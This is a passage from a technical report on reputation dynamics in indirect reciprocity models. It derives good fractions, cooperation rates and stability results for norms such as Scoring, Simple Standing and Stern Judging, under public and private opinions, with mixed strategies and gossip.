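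For quadratic equations, 1 − F′ changes with g, so its value at g* describes recovery only from small disturbances. This value can be read directly from the solution formula, where it is the square root. The recovery rate is 0.942 for the leading-eight version of Staying and 0.961 for the abstaining version, both close to the rate for Simple Standing. Recovery from larger disturbances can differ. If only 1 per cent of people are good at the start, the good share reaches one half after 4.8 units of time under the abstaining version, compared with 0.7 under Simple Standing. The abstaining version is slower because observers give hardly any new verdicts while almost every recipient is bad. The stability analysis of Morsky and colleagues yields the same recovery rates for Scoring, Simple Standing and abstaining Staying when everyone is a discriminator.

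### From reputations to cooperation

A discriminator helps if the recipient is good and the donation succeeds, so the predicted share of encounters that end in help is (1 − e1)g*.

| Norm | Good fraction g* | Recovery rate | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring, Shunning | 0.338 | 0.059 | 0.331 |
| Simple Standing, Stern Judging | 0.962 | 1.019 | 0.942 |
| Staying, observers abstain | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.942 |
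| Staying, leading-eight version | 0.960 | 0.942 | 0.941 |

With b = 3 and c = 1, the average net gain per encounter is 1.88 under Simple Standing and 0.66 under Scoring.

Failed donations (rate e1) reduce cooperation more than assessment errors (rate e2). When errors are rare, the cooperation rate under Simple Standing is roughly 1 − 2e1 − e2. The factor of 2 arises because the recipient of a failed donation gets nothing and the donor then loses help too. An assessment error has only the second effect. If e1 = 0.05 and e2 = 0.01, the exact rate is 0.897, and with the two values swapped it is 0.932. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* finds the same asymmetry across the leading eight, whose payoffs drop to between 80 and 90 per cent of the maximum when e1 is 0.05 and e2 is 0.01.

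Other action rules need a longer formula, since some donors also take their own reputation into account. With P(X,Y) equal to 1 if a donor with reputation X means to help a recipient with reputation Y and 0 otherwise, the cooperation rate is

(1 − e1){g*²P(G,G) + g*(1 − g*)[P(G,B) + P(B,G)] + (1 − g*)²P(B,B)}.

If people judge by Simple Standing but bad donors also help bad recipients, the good fraction remains 0.962, because Simple Standing approves of any act towards a bad recipient. Cooperation rises only from 0.942 to 0.944, since two bad people rarely meet.

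A high good fraction does not guarantee much cooperation. If a norm assigns every donor a good reputation and no donor ever helps, g* is 0.98 and the cooperation rate is zero. The labels are also arbitrary. Swapping "good" and "bad" throughout Stern Judging and the discriminator's action rule changes g* to 0.038, but people help exactly as often as before. Peña and colleagues therefore evaluate only one of each such mirror-image pair, and compare those that remain by cooperation rate instead of good fraction.

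### Recent uses of the calculation

Studies of which norms can last still begin by computing g*. Glynatsi and colleagues use it to calculate how much future help a good reputation brings, and then whether a norm can resist rival strategies. They find that Staying withstands the widest range of error rates among the leading eight, and that Simple Standing and Stern Judging have the same limits.

Peña and colleagues calculated g* and the cooperation rate for all their pairings of a norm with a strategy, with both error rates at 0.02. One group of 1,024 pairings was highly cooperative and highly stable across several kinds of social dilemma. In each of these pairings, discriminating players follow a norm that approves exactly the conduct their strategy prescribes. Stern Judging with discriminators belongs to this group, but Simple Standing does not, because it also approves of people who help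 the bad.

*Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* considers rare newcomers with a rival strategy who sometimes stereotype, ignoring a recipient's own reputation and using the established population's average reputation, g*, instead. With b = 1.5 and c = 1, the number of cooperative pairings of norm and strategy that can resist these newcomers rises from 25 if the newcomers never stereotype to 60 if they always do. Eight of the additional pairings use the same norms as the leading eight and differ from them only in what a bad donor does when meeting a bad recipient.

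## Coupled equations for a mix of helpers, refusers and discriminators

A single good fraction describes everyone only if everyone follows the same rule. Suppose now that Anna helps whoever asks, Dan refuses everybody, and Carla helps only people with a good reputation. They live in the same town and observers judge them by the same norm, but their reputations settle at different levels. Each of the three strategies therefore needs its own good fraction: gX for helpers, gY for refusers and gZ for discriminators. Their shares x, y and z stay fixed while reputations settle, and assessment is still public. The good fraction of the whole population is the weighted average

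g = x gX + y gY + z gZ.

### One equation for each strategy

The derivation is the same as before, except that it follows the donors of one strategy at a time. If x = 0.2, a population of 100 people has 20 helpers. A helper is the donor in 1/5 of all rounds, and a change in one helper's reputation moves gX by 1/20. The product is 1/100, so x cancels and helpers are judged at the same rate as everybody else. The rate of change of gX is the probability that a helper is judged good after a round as donor, minus gX.

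That chance depends on the recipient. After meeting a good recipient, a donor who meant to help comes out good with probability ε and a donor who refused with probability e2, under all five norms. For bad recipients, write u for the chance that a donor who means to help comes out good, and v for the chance that a donor who refuses does. For every norm except Staying, the equations are

dgX/dt = εg + u(1 − g) − gX

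dgY/dt = e2g + v(1 − g) − gY

dgZ/dt = εg + v(1 − g) − gZ.

The equation for discriminators has the same first term as the one for helpers and the same second term as the one for refusers, because discriminators help good recipients and refuse bad ones.

| Norm | u (means to help a bad recipient) | v (refuses a bad recipient) |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | ε | e2 |
| Shunning | e2 | e2 |
| Simple Standing | 1 − e2 | 1 − e2 |
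| Stern Judging | 1 − ε | 1 − e2 |

Under Stern Judging, helping Dan would earn Anna a bad reputation. The entry 1 − ε is the probability that she gets a good one anyway when she means to help him, either because her help fails and the observer correctly records a refusal, or because her help arrives and the observer judges it wrongly. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024) reduces the whole table to two formulas that are convenient in a program. Let qC be the probability that the norm counts helping a bad recipient as good, and qD the same for refusing one. Then u = qC(ε − e2) + qD(1 − ε − e2) + e2 and v = qD(1 − 2e2) + e2. Stern Judging, for instance, has qC = 0 and qD = 1.

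Under Staying, a donor who meets a bad recipient keeps their old reputation. The equation for helpers is then dgX/dt = εg + gX(1 − g) − gX, which simplifies to g(ε − gX). Similarly, dgY/dt = g(e2 − gY) and dgZ/dt = g(ε − gZ). The factor g appears because donors are reassessed only when they meet good recipients.

*Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation* derives the same expressions for the other four norms from a model in which observers hold private opinions. A fully empathetic observer judges a donor by the donor's own view of the recipient, so disagreement about the recipient does not affect the judgment, just as under public assessment.

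### Solving for the average first

The three equations are coupled only through g. Helpers' reputations affect refusers' reputations, for example, only by changing how often a refuser meets a good recipient. This makes the system much easier to solve than three coupled equations usually are. Multiply each equation by the share of its strategy and add them up, and the separate good fractions disappear:

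dg/dt = pG g + pB(1 − g) − g.

Here pG = ε(1 − y) + e2y is the chance that a random donor comes out good after meeting a good recipient, and pB = ux + v(1 − x) is the corresponding chance for a bad recipient. Setting the rate of change to zero gives

g* = pB/(1 − pG + pB).

Substituting g* into the right-hand side of each strategy's equation then gives gX, gY and gZ. For Staying, the average obeys dg/dt = g(pG − g), and its nonzero stationary state is pG. Written out, these are the formulas that Morsky and colleagues give for the five norms:

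| Norm | Stationary good fraction g* |
|---|---|
| Scoring | [εx + e2(1 − x)] / [1 − (ε − e2)z] |
| Shunning | e2 / [1 − (ε − e2)(1 − y)] |
| Staying | ε(1 − y) + e2y |
| Simple Standing | (1 − e2) / [2 − e2 − ε(1 − y) − e2y] |
| Stern Judging | [1 − εx − e2(1 − x)] / [2 − εx − e2(1 − x) − ε(1 − y) − e2y] |

When z = 1, the formulas for g* reduce to the values for a population of discriminators. Under Shunning, Staying and Simple Standing, helpers and discriminators earn identical reputations, so g* depends on the share of refusers, y, but not on how the rest of the population divides between helpers, x, and discriminators, z.

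### A worked mix

In a population of 20 per cent helpers, 10 per cent refusers and 70 per cent discriminators, with both error rates at 0.02 as before, pG = 0.9608 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.8667 under any norm.

Under Simple Standing pB is 0.98, since donors come out good after meeting a bad recipient unless the observer makes a mistake. The average is

g* = 0.98/(1 − 0.8667 + 0.98) = 0.98/1.1133 = 0.880.

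Helpers and discriminators are good with probability 0.9608 × 0.880 + 0.98 × 0.120 = 0.963, and refusers with probability 0.02 × 0.880 + 0.98 × 0.120 = 0.135. As a check, the average weighted by the groups' shares is 0.9 × 0.963 + 0.1 × 0.135 = 0.880.

The cooperation rate now has a contribution from helpers, who ignore reputations, and one from discriminators:

(1 − e1)(x + z g*) = 0.98 × (0.2 + 0.7 × 0.880) = 0.800.

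The good fraction must be calculated for the mixed population. Using 0.962, the value for discriminators alone, gives an incorrect result of 0.856 because it leaves out the discriminators' refusals to help people like Dan.

Stern Judging changes only pB, which becomes 0.0392 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.792. The average falls to 0.792/0.925 = 0.856, and the cooperation rate falls to 0.783. The same steps give the rest of the table.

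| Norm | Helpers | Refusers | Discriminators | Average g* | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 0.961 | 0.020 | 0.594 | 0.610 | 0.614 |
| Shunning | 0.143 | 0.020 | 0.143 | 0.130 | 0.286 |
| Staying | 0.961 | 0.020 | 0.961 | 0.867 | 0.791 |
| Simple Standing | 0.963 | 0.135 | 0.963 | 0.880 | 0.800 |
| Stern Judging | 0.828 | 0.158 | 0.964 | 0.856 | 0.783 |

The pairs of norms that gave the same results among discriminators give different results in the mix. Scoring and Shunning both had g* = 0.338 among discriminators. Under Scoring, g* rises to 0.610 in the mix because Anna's reputation never depends on whom she meets, so helpers provide a steady supply of good recipients. Under Shunning, g* falls because helpers lose their good reputations by meeting bad recipients as easily as discriminators do, and refusers ensure that there are always bad recipients to meet. Two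 thirds of the cooperation under Shunning comes from helpers, who ignore reputation.

Simple Standing and Stern Judging differ less, and almost entirely in how helpers are judged. When Anna helps Dan, observers who follow Stern Judging think less of her, so helpers have a lower good fraction (0.828) than discriminators (0.964).

*Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* uses the same formula for the cooperation rate, which in turn affects a shared resource, such as a fish stock. The resource recovers when θ times the cooperation rate exceeds the rate of refusal, where θ measures how strongly the environment responds to cooperation. At a cooperation rate of 0.800, θ must be above 0.25 for the resource to recover.

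### How far apart the strategies end up

Subtracting one equation from another shows how well observers can tell the strategies apart. For every norm but Staying, the stationary gap between discriminators and refusers is

gZ − gY = (ε − e2)g*.

The two strategies behave differently only towards good recipients, so the gap is proportional to the number of good recipients. Sasaki and colleagues call the factor ε − e2 "social visibility". It equals (1 − e1)(1 − 2e2), or 0.941 in the running example. Under Staying, the gap is 0.941 for any g*, because encounters with bad recipients don't reduce it.

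Helpers and discriminators act differently only towards bad recipients, so gX − gZ = (u − v)(1 − g*). This difference is zero under Shunning, Simple Standing and Staying. Helpers look better than discriminators under Scoring, where u − v is 0.941, and worse under Stern Judging, where it is −0.941. In both cases the gap grows with the share of bad people.

Refusers can therefore improve each other's reputations. When one refuser turns down another who happens to be bad, observers record a justified refusal. Under Simple Standing, a lone refuser in a large population of discriminators is good with probability 0.057. One person cannot shift the average, so this calculation inserts g* = 0.962 into the refusers' equation. (Wei and colleagues treat rare newcomers in their group games the same way.) With 10 per cent refusers the probability rises to 0.135, and in a population of only refusers it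 is 0.5. Stern Judging also gives 0.5 in a population of only refusers. Sasaki and colleagues say this effect makes it hard for discriminators to gain a foothold among refusers under these two norms. Under Scoring and Shunning, discriminators fail to gain a foothold for a different reason. Refusers stay at 0.02, but a lone discriminator meets almost nobody good and reaches only 0.039. Under Staying, the discriminator reaches 0.961 while refusers stay at 0.02. Which strategy then spreads depends on payoffs as well as reputations.

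### Testing stability with the Jacobian matrix

With one variable, it was enough to check the sign of dg/dt on either side of g*. With three variables, a disturbance can take many forms. For instance, a false rumour that directly hurt only the helpers' reputations would then change the discriminators' good fraction too. The standard tool for such cases is the Jacobian matrix, a table that records how the rate of change of each variable (the rows) responds to a small increase in each variable (the columns).

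Scoring is the easiest case to do by hand. Its equations are

dgX/dt = ε − gX

dgY/dt = e2 − gY

dgZ/dt = e2 + (ε − e2)(x gX + y gY + z gZ) − gZ.

The first equation contains only gX, with a coefficient of −1, and the second only gY. In the third, a small increase in gX raises the rate by (ε − e2)x, and likewise for the others. The matrix is

| | gX | gY | gZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| dgX/dt | −1 | 0 | 0 |
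| dgY/dt | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| dgZ/dt | (ε − e2)x | (ε − e2)y | (ε − e2)z − 1 |

In the worked mix the bottom row is 0.188, 0.094 and −0.341.

The eigenvalues of the matrix determine whether a disturbance grows or dies away. Some disturbances keep their proportions as they change, so all their parts are multiplied by the same factor e^(λt), where λ is an eigenvalue. A general disturbance is normally a sum of such pieces, as the University of Sheffield's *Linear stability analysis* explains for two variables. A piece grows if the real part of λ is positive and dies away if it is negative. If λ is a complex number, the piece also oscillates.

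To find the eigenvalues, one subtracts λ from each diagonal entry and sets the determinant of the result to zero. All the entries above the diagonal are zero here, so the determinant is just the product of the diagonal entries:

(−1 − λ)(−1 − λ)[(ε − e2)z − 1 − λ] = 0.

The solutions are −1, −1 and (ε − e2)z − 1. The third is −0.341 in the worked mix. When there are errors, it is negative for any mix, because ε − e2 is less than 1 and z is at most 1.

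According to the University of Alberta's *Linear Stability Analysis for Systems of Ordinary Differential Equations*, a stationary state is stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part and unstable if at least one has a positive real part. The test is inconclusive if the largest real part is exactly zero. This happens in a population of discriminators when scoring is free of errors. The third eigenvalue is then 1 − 1 = 0, which fits the earlier finding that every value of g is stationary.

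A disturbance in one group can also spread to another. Suppose a rumour lowers the helpers' good fraction by 0.1 in the worked mix. Their loss fades as e^(−t), but in the meantime discriminators meet more people who look bad, refuse them, and lose reputation for it. The discriminators' good fraction falls by about 0.011 over the first 1.6 units of time, then recovers at the slower rate of 0.341. This is still almost six times the rate of 0.059 in a population of discriminators alone. Helpers and refusers interrupt the chains of bad reputations, because under Scoring their reputations do not depend on whom they meet. One bad reputation leads to 0.7 × 0.941 = 0.66 more, so the average chain length is 2.9 instead of 17.

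### What holds for all five norms

The same calculation works for Shunning, Simple Standing and Stern Judging, although their matrices have fewer zeros. The eigenvalues are again −1, −1 and pG − pB − 1. The third describes how the population average returns to g*, at the rate 1 − pG + pB, which is also the denominator of the formula for g*. The two eigenvalues of −1 describe disturbances that don't change the average, such as a rumour that helps the reputation of helpers exactly as much as it harms that of discriminators. These disturbances fade as each person acts as donor again and is judged again.

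In the worked mix, the average returns at a rate of 0.153 under Shunning, 0.925 under Stern Judging and 1.113 under Simple Standing. When observers sometimes err, pG is less than 1 and pB is greater than 0, so the third eigenvalue is always negative.

Morsky and colleagues did this analysis for general error rates and arbitrary shares of the three strategies. They prove that each of the five norms has exactly one stable stationary state under public assessment, and, with additional equations, that the same holds under private assessment. Models of how strategies evolve had long relied on reputations reaching such a state, but hardly anyone had checked that they do.

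Venturi's *Stability analysis of equilibria in nonlinear systems* explains a limitation of the Jacobian test for nonlinear equations. The matrix describes the true motion only in some neighbourhood of the stationary state, and only if no eigenvalue has a zero real part. The test alone therefore can't rule out that a population starting far away ends up somewhere else. This limitation doesn't matter for four of the five public systems, Scoring, Shunning, Simple Standing and Stern Judging, because their equations are linear. For each of them, the Jacobian is the same everywhere and describes disturbances of any size, so if the stationary state is stable, the population converges to it from every possible start.

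Staying is the exception, because its equations contain products such as g gX. It has two stationary states. At the cooperative one, all three eigenvalues equal −g*, or −0.867 in the worked mix. The other is g = 0, as it is among discriminators alone, and its eigenvalues are 0, 0 and pG = 0.867. The two zeros alone would leave the test undecided, but the positive eigenvalue makes the state unstable. A few good people are enough to move the population away from it, since donors who meet them can earn good reputations. The last good person cannot lose that reputation, because losing it requires meeting another good person.

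The Jacobian at these two points doesn't settle what happens in between, but the equation for the average does. dg/dt = g(pG − g) is the logistic equation, familiar from population growth, and its solution from a starting value g0 above zero is

g(t) = pG / [1 + (pG/g0 − 1)e^(−pG t)].

It approaches pG from any such start, and once g is away from zero, each strategy's good fraction approaches its own stationary value. If 1 per cent of the mix in the worked example is good at first, half is good after 5.5 units of time. Convergence is slower when refusers are common. With 90 per cent refusers, the rate near the stationary state drops to 0.114, so small disturbances take six units to halve. A simulation of a few discriminators among many refusers therefore needs a long run before its reputations are usable.

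### Where a mix can break the guarantee

The mix matters more for norms that consider the donor's earlier reputation. In a population with one strategy, such norms led to a quadratic with a single root between 0 and 1. With three strategies, each strategy's good fraction is a ratio of two linear expressions in g, and combining the ratios gives a polynomial of degree up to four. If observers make errors, this polynomial always has at least one root between 0 and 1, but it may have more. Morsky and colleagues mention unpublished work in which third-order norms have two stable states. They also expect that small populations, or people who meet only their network neighbours, may fail to settle at a unique level.

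Nonlinear reputation equations can also have a unique stable state, but this must be proved separately. Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*, model observers who account for errors. An observer who sees a refusal weighs the chance that the donor meant to help, taking into account how common good people are. This makes the chance of a good verdict nonlinear in g. They prove that reputations still converge to a single stable state for any given mix under both Scoring and Shunning. Under Shunning that state is g = 0, so every discriminator ends up behaving like a refuser.

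## Private opinions: adding an equation for agreement

When everyone shares the same opinions, a discriminator who refuses to help Dan does so knowing that every observer also sees Dan as bad. When opinions are private, Ben decides whether to help Dan by his own opinion of Dan, and Carla judges that decision by her own opinion of Dan, so the good fraction g is no longer enough to predict her verdict. If g is 0.5, Ben and Carla might agree about every recipient or about only half of them. Under Stern Judging without errors, Carla would judge Ben good every time in the first case and only half the time in the second.

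### Two opinions of the same recipient

The missing information is g2, the probability that two random observers both see a random person as good, which can be calculated from the image matrix. In the table of the four neighbours' opinions, all observers see Anna and Carla as good. Of the three pairs of observers who can judge Ben, one pair agrees that he is good, and no pair agrees that Dan is good. So g2 = (1 + 1 + 1/3 + 0)/4 = 0.583, compared with g = 0.75. g2 would equal g if everyone agreed about everyone, and g², or 0.5625, if opinions were independent.

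Now that opinions are private, a discriminator and an observer can each see the recipient as good or bad independently of the other, which gives four cases. As before, when the observer sees the recipient as bad, u is the chance that a donor who means to help is judged good, and v is the chance that a donor who refuses is judged good.

| Donor sees recipient as | Observer sees recipient as | Probability | Donor's intention | Chance of a good verdict |
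|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | g2 | help | ε |
| good | bad | g − g2 | help | u |
| bad | good | g − g2 | refuse | e2 |
| bad | bad | 1 − 2g + g2 | refuse | v |

Both rows in which the views differ have the same probability, because donor and observer are interchangeable as holders of opinions. In a population of discriminators, the chance of a good verdict is therefore

F = εg2 + (u + e2)(g − g2) + v(1 − 2g + g2).

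Reputations are stationary when F = g, as under public assessment, but this is one equation with two unknowns. The equations for helpers and refusers don't change, because both types act the same way whatever they think of the recipient.

### One observer per encounter

How g2 changes depends on how many people watch each encounter. In *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017) simulated 100 players who each observed a game with probability 0.01, so about one person saw each game on average. They used simulations because private opinions were hard to treat analytically. A year later they published a solution for the case of exactly one observer, which they called solitary observation. Morsky and colleagues build their private equations on this solution.

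Suppose that Anna and Carla each have an opinion of Ben. Carla watches one of his encounters and replaces hers. Anna wasn't there, so Carla's new opinion is good with probability F, whatever Anna thinks of him. The probability that both see Ben as good was g2 before the update and is Fg after it, a change of Fg − g2. Anna replaces her opinion as often as Carla does, which contributes the same amount again. If each opinion is updated at rate 1, the two equations are

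dg/dt = F − g

dg2/dt = 2(Fg − g2).

With private opinions, each round replaces one entry of the image matrix instead of a whole column. A unit of time therefore takes about N² rounds. For 100 people, that is 9,900 rounds, compared with 100 under public assessment.

Morsky and colleagues write the second equation without the factor of 2, because they count the updates of only one member of each pair. Both versions have the same stationary state, since Fg − g2 is zero in either case. With the factor, the difference between g2 and g² obeys a very simple equation:

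d(g2 − g²)/dt = 2(Fg − g2) − 2g(F − g) = −2(g2 − g²).

Any agreement beyond what chance would produce decays as e^(−2t), halving every 0.35 units of time. Nothing replenishes it, because no two people ever judge the same encounter. Opinions therefore end up independent even if everyone starts in complete agreement.

Omitting the factor distorts the approach to the stationary state. While g is rising, g2 can fall below g², which is impossible in a large population because the average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average. Small disturbances also appear to fade too slowly, at a rate of 0.198 instead of 0.392 under Simple Standing at the running error rates.

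Once g2 = g², a population of discriminators is back to one variable:

F(g) = εg² + (u + e2)g(1 − g) + v(1 − g)².

*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) gives this equation in more general notation. It has the same form as the equation for third-order norms under public assessment, if R(X,Y) is now the chance of a good verdict when the donor sees the recipient as X and the observer sees the recipient as Y. The quadratic formula still applies, as does the proof that exactly one root lies between 0 and 1. Staying needs its own equation because observers who see the recipient as bad record nothing.

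### The running example with private opinions

With both error rates at 0.02, private opinions have very different effects on the five norms in a population of discriminators.

| Norm | Public g* | Private g* | Private recovery rate | Private cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 0.338 | 0.338 | 0.059 | 0.331 |
| Shunning | 0.338 | 0.020 | 0.962 | 0.020 |
| Staying, observers abstain | 0.961 | 0.338 | 0.020 | 0.331 |
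| Simple Standing | 0.962 | 0.833 | 0.392 | 0.817 |
| Stern Judging | 0.962 | 0.500 | 1.019 | 0.490 |

Under Scoring, people agree less about who is good when opinions are private, but they help just as often, because the observer ignores the recipient's reputation. With u = ε and v = e2, the terms in g2 cancel and F is again εg + e2(1 − g).

**Simple Standing.** Here u and v are both 1 − e2, and the condition F = g can be rearranged into

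(1 − ε)g² = (1 − e2)(1 − g)².

If both error rates equal e, then 1 − ε = 2e(1 − e), and the equation reduces to (1 − g)² = 2eg². Taking square roots gives

g* = 1/(1 + √(2e)).

For e = 0.02 this is 1/1.2 = 0.833. Murase and Hilbe get 0.875 for the same norm because they assume that intended donations never fail.

The square root comes from the way a mistake spreads. Suppose Anna alone mistakenly has a bad opinion of Ben. On average she meets him once as a donor before she replaces that opinion, and she refuses to help. The observer almost certainly thinks well of Ben and so judges Anna bad, which adds a second mistaken opinion to the chain. Under public assessment the chain would have stopped at Ben, since everyone would have accepted Anna's refusal. With private opinions, it stops only if the observer also thinks badly of Ben, which has probability 1 − g. Since a share 1 − g of all opinions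 is bad, chains end at a rate of about (1 − g)². Bad opinions therefore accumulate until this rate balances the rate of new errors.

Better observation reduces the bad fraction proportionally less under private assessment than under public assessment. Cutting both error rates from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent lowers the bad fraction from 3.8 to 0.2 per cent under public assessment, and from 16.7 to 4.3 per cent under private assessment. When errors are rare, the private bad fraction is roughly the square root of the public one.

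Under Stern Judging without errors, an observer judges a discriminating donor good if the two agree about the recipient and bad if they disagree. If half of all opinions are good and opinions are independent, two people agree half the time, so half of the new verdicts are also good. With errors, the four combinations of views are still equally likely at g = 1/2, and their probabilities of a good verdict sum to ε + (1 − ε) + e2 + (1 − e2) = 2, so F = 2/4 = 1/2 at any error rate.

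Without errors, g = 1 would also be stationary. With errors, that second root moves to 1.04, outside the possible range, so a population that starts out unanimously good drifts away from unanimity. At the error rates used here, the good fraction falls to 0.75 after 2.6 units of time and to 0.6 after 3.9. Okada and colleagues call the underlying difficulty a "justification dilemma", in which a refusal that the donor considers justified may not seem justified to the observer.

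Under Shunning, errors aside, a donor earns a good reputation only if both the donor and the observer see the recipient as good. The equation is g = e2 + (ε − e2)g², and its solution is 0.0204. Nearly all of these good opinions are assessment errors. Good opinions are rare because each new one requires two independent good opinions of the recipient, whereas one shared good opinion is enough under public assessment.

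Staying has the largest absolute fall, from 0.961 to 0.338, which is surprising because it tolerates errors so well when opinions are public. Observers who see the recipient as bad keep their old opinion of the donor. When an observer sees the recipient as good, the donor independently agrees with probability g, so the observer judges the donor good with probability εg + e2(1 − g), as under Scoring. Reputations settle very slowly. If everyone starts with a good reputation, the good fraction takes about 36 units of time to fall to one half, so a short simulation can easily miss the decline.

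In the simulations of Okada and colleagues, however, Staying reached a cooperation rate of 95 per cent under private assessment, averaged over the runs that ended with more than half of encounters cooperative. The difference is that strategies could evolve in those runs, and helpers settled among the discriminators. If even 5 per cent of the population are helpers and the rest are discriminators, the equations put the fraction of good reputations at 0.682 instead of 0.338.

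### Agreement in a mixed population

If people follow different strategies, each strategy has its own g2 as well as its own good fraction. The derivation is unchanged, so for discriminators, for example, it gives

dgZ2/dt = 2(FZ gZ − gZ2),

where gZ2 is the chance that two observers both see a random discriminator as good and FZ is the chance that a discriminator gets a good verdict. In the stationary state gZ2 = gZ², and likewise for the other strategies. The population average is

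g2 = x gX² + y gY² + z gZ².

This is larger than g² whenever the strategies have different reputations. If Carla sees a stranger as good, the stranger is probably not a refuser, so Anna is more likely to see the stranger as good too. Their opinions are independent only when the strangers they judge all have the same strategy.

The earlier mix of 20 per cent helpers, 10 per cent refusers and 70 per cent discriminators now has these stationary values:

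| Norm | Helpers | Refusers | Discriminators | Average g* | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 0.961 | 0.020 | 0.594 | 0.610 | 0.614 |
| Shunning | 0.044 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.213 |
| Staying | 0.961 | 0.020 | 0.828 | 0.774 | 0.727 |
| Simple Standing | 0.964 | 0.193 | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.758 |
| Stern Judging | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.539 |

Under Simple Standing, g2 is 0.716, compared with 0.671 for g². Helpers and discriminators had the same reputation when opinions were public, but with private opinions discriminators have a worse one, because some observers mistake discriminators' refusals for unprovoked ones. The same happens under Staying.

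Stern Judging fails more completely. Observers see half of the recipients as good, so they judge helping to be good half the time, and refusing to help equally often. Reputations then carry no information about how anyone behaves. The remaining cooperation comes from players who always help and from discriminators, who in effect help at random half the time.

### Stability of the larger system

With three strategies there are six equations, three for good fractions and three for agreement. Their Jacobian matrix has six eigenvalues, which are awkward to write out for general error rates. Morsky and colleagues use the Routh–Hurwitz test instead, which determines whether all the roots of a polynomial have negative real parts without solving for them. For a cubic

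λ³ + k2λ² + k1λ + k0,

the test requires all three coefficients to be positive and the product k2k1 to exceed k0. Under Simple Standing and Shunning, the polynomial for the eigenvalues splits into (λ + 1)³ and a cubic of this kind. Stern Judging leads to a quartic, with a longer list of conditions, and Staying to a quadratic. Morsky and colleagues show that the conditions hold for every mix of the three strategies and all the error rates they allow. Scoring needs no new proof because its good fractions don't depend on agreement. Staying also has its stationary state at g = 0, which is unstable.

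These proofs apply to the equations without the factor of 2. Restoring it changes the coefficients, so the test has to be repeated. In the worked mix under Simple Standing, the corrected eigenvalues are −0.47, −1, −1.16 and −2 (repeated three times), so the state is still stable.

Like the earlier Jacobian test, these proofs establish only local stability, which means that the system returns to the stationary state after a small disturbance. A system with several variables could have a single stationary state and also a cycle in which reputations rise and fall forever.

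For a population of discriminators, the corrected equations allow a global argument. The difference g2 − g² tends to zero from any starting point, leaving an equation for g alone that has a single root between 0 and 1 for every norm except Staying. Since g rises below this root and falls above it, g cannot cycle. The argument does not extend to a general mix of strategies, where three good fractions still interact after the extra agreement has faded. Morsky and colleagues also report, from unpublished work, that reputations may not converge when observers judge a donor from several observations.

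### The line from independence to full agreement

Public assessment and solitary observation are the two extremes of a range. Murase and Hilbe describe a position in that range with two numbers, h and h_G. h is the good fraction g, and h_G is g2/g, the chance that Anna sees a person as good given that Carla does. h_G equals g when opinions are independent and 1 when they agree completely.

For a given norm, h_G determines the good fraction. Replacing g2 by g h_G in the condition F = g and solving for g gives, for Simple Standing,

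g = (1 − e2)/[2(1 − e2) − (ε − e2)h_G],

and for Stern Judging,

g = (1 − e2)/[2(1 − e2) − (ε − e2)(2h_G − 1)].

The second formula is the first with h_G replaced by 2h_G − 1, so a loss of agreement counts double under Stern Judging. At the running error rates, the good fraction is 0.880 under Simple Standing when h_G is 0.90, and it is already that low under Stern Judging when h_G is 0.95. Under Simple Standing, a disagreement harms the donor only if the donor sees the recipient as bad and the observer sees the recipient as good. Under Stern Judging, the opposite disagreement does as much harm, because the observer then disapproves of the donor's help.

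The good fraction rises with agreement under both norms, but Murase and Hilbe caution that this need not hold for every norm; under Scoring, for instance, it stays constant. They then use the same two numbers to determine which norms can resist rival strategies.

The condition F = g does not determine where on the line a population will be, which depends on how people come to share opinions. They may talk to each other, or they may witness the same acts, in which case h_G depends on how goodness varies among individuals.

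### How much gossip does it take?

In *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023) describe people who alternate between observing and gossiping. Everyone first forms a new private opinion of each donor, based on one randomly chosen act. They then gossip for T rounds. In each round, every person adopts a randomly chosen peer's view of the person under discussion. People then base their next donations and judgments on the resulting opinions.

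In one such round, Anna and Carla ask the same peer about Ben with probability 1/N, and then they agree about him. Otherwise they adopt the views of two different peers, who are as likely to disagree as Anna and Carla were before. Each round therefore multiplies the probability of disagreement by 1 − 1/N, and T rounds multiply it by (1 − 1/N)^T. In a large population this factor is close to e^(−τ), where τ = T/N.

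Before the gossip starts, opinions are independent, so the chance that Anna sees Ben as good and Carla sees him as bad is g(1 − g). Afterwards it is g − g2, by the definition of g2. Hence

g − g2 = g(1 − g)e^(−τ).

Copying does not favour good or bad opinions, so g stays the same during gossip. Gossip still changes its stationary value, because people who agree more judge each other's refusals differently. Biologists use the same calculation for the loss of genetic variety in a small population, where each individual in a new generation copies a random parent.

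In Murase and Hilbe's notation, the rule is 1 − h_G = (1 − g)e^(−τ). Substituting it into the condition F = g gives the following values at the error rates used throughout this report.

| Gossip τ | g*, Simple Standing | g*, Stern Judging | h_G, Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.862 | 0.548 | 0.591 |
| 0.4 | 0.912 | 0.703 | 0.801 |
| 1 | 0.943 | 0.901 | 0.964 |
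| 3 | 0.960 | 0.958 | 0.998 |
| unlimited | 0.962 | 0.962 | 1 |

Under Stern Judging, the effect of gossip is self-reinforcing. A little more agreement produces more good verdicts, and as the fraction of good reputations rises above one half, independent observers agree more often even before they talk. Most of the gain comes between τ = 0.1 and τ = 1.

These amounts of gossip are large. In a population of 100, τ = 1 means that each person consults a peer 100 times about every other person between one private observation and the next. Across the population, this makes 10,000 consultations about Ben alone. Half as many are enough if people copy one another in turn, as in Murase and Hilbe's simulation, instead of all at once. The number of consultations per person still grows in proportion to the population, so peer-to-peer gossip is unlikely to produce full agreement in a city.

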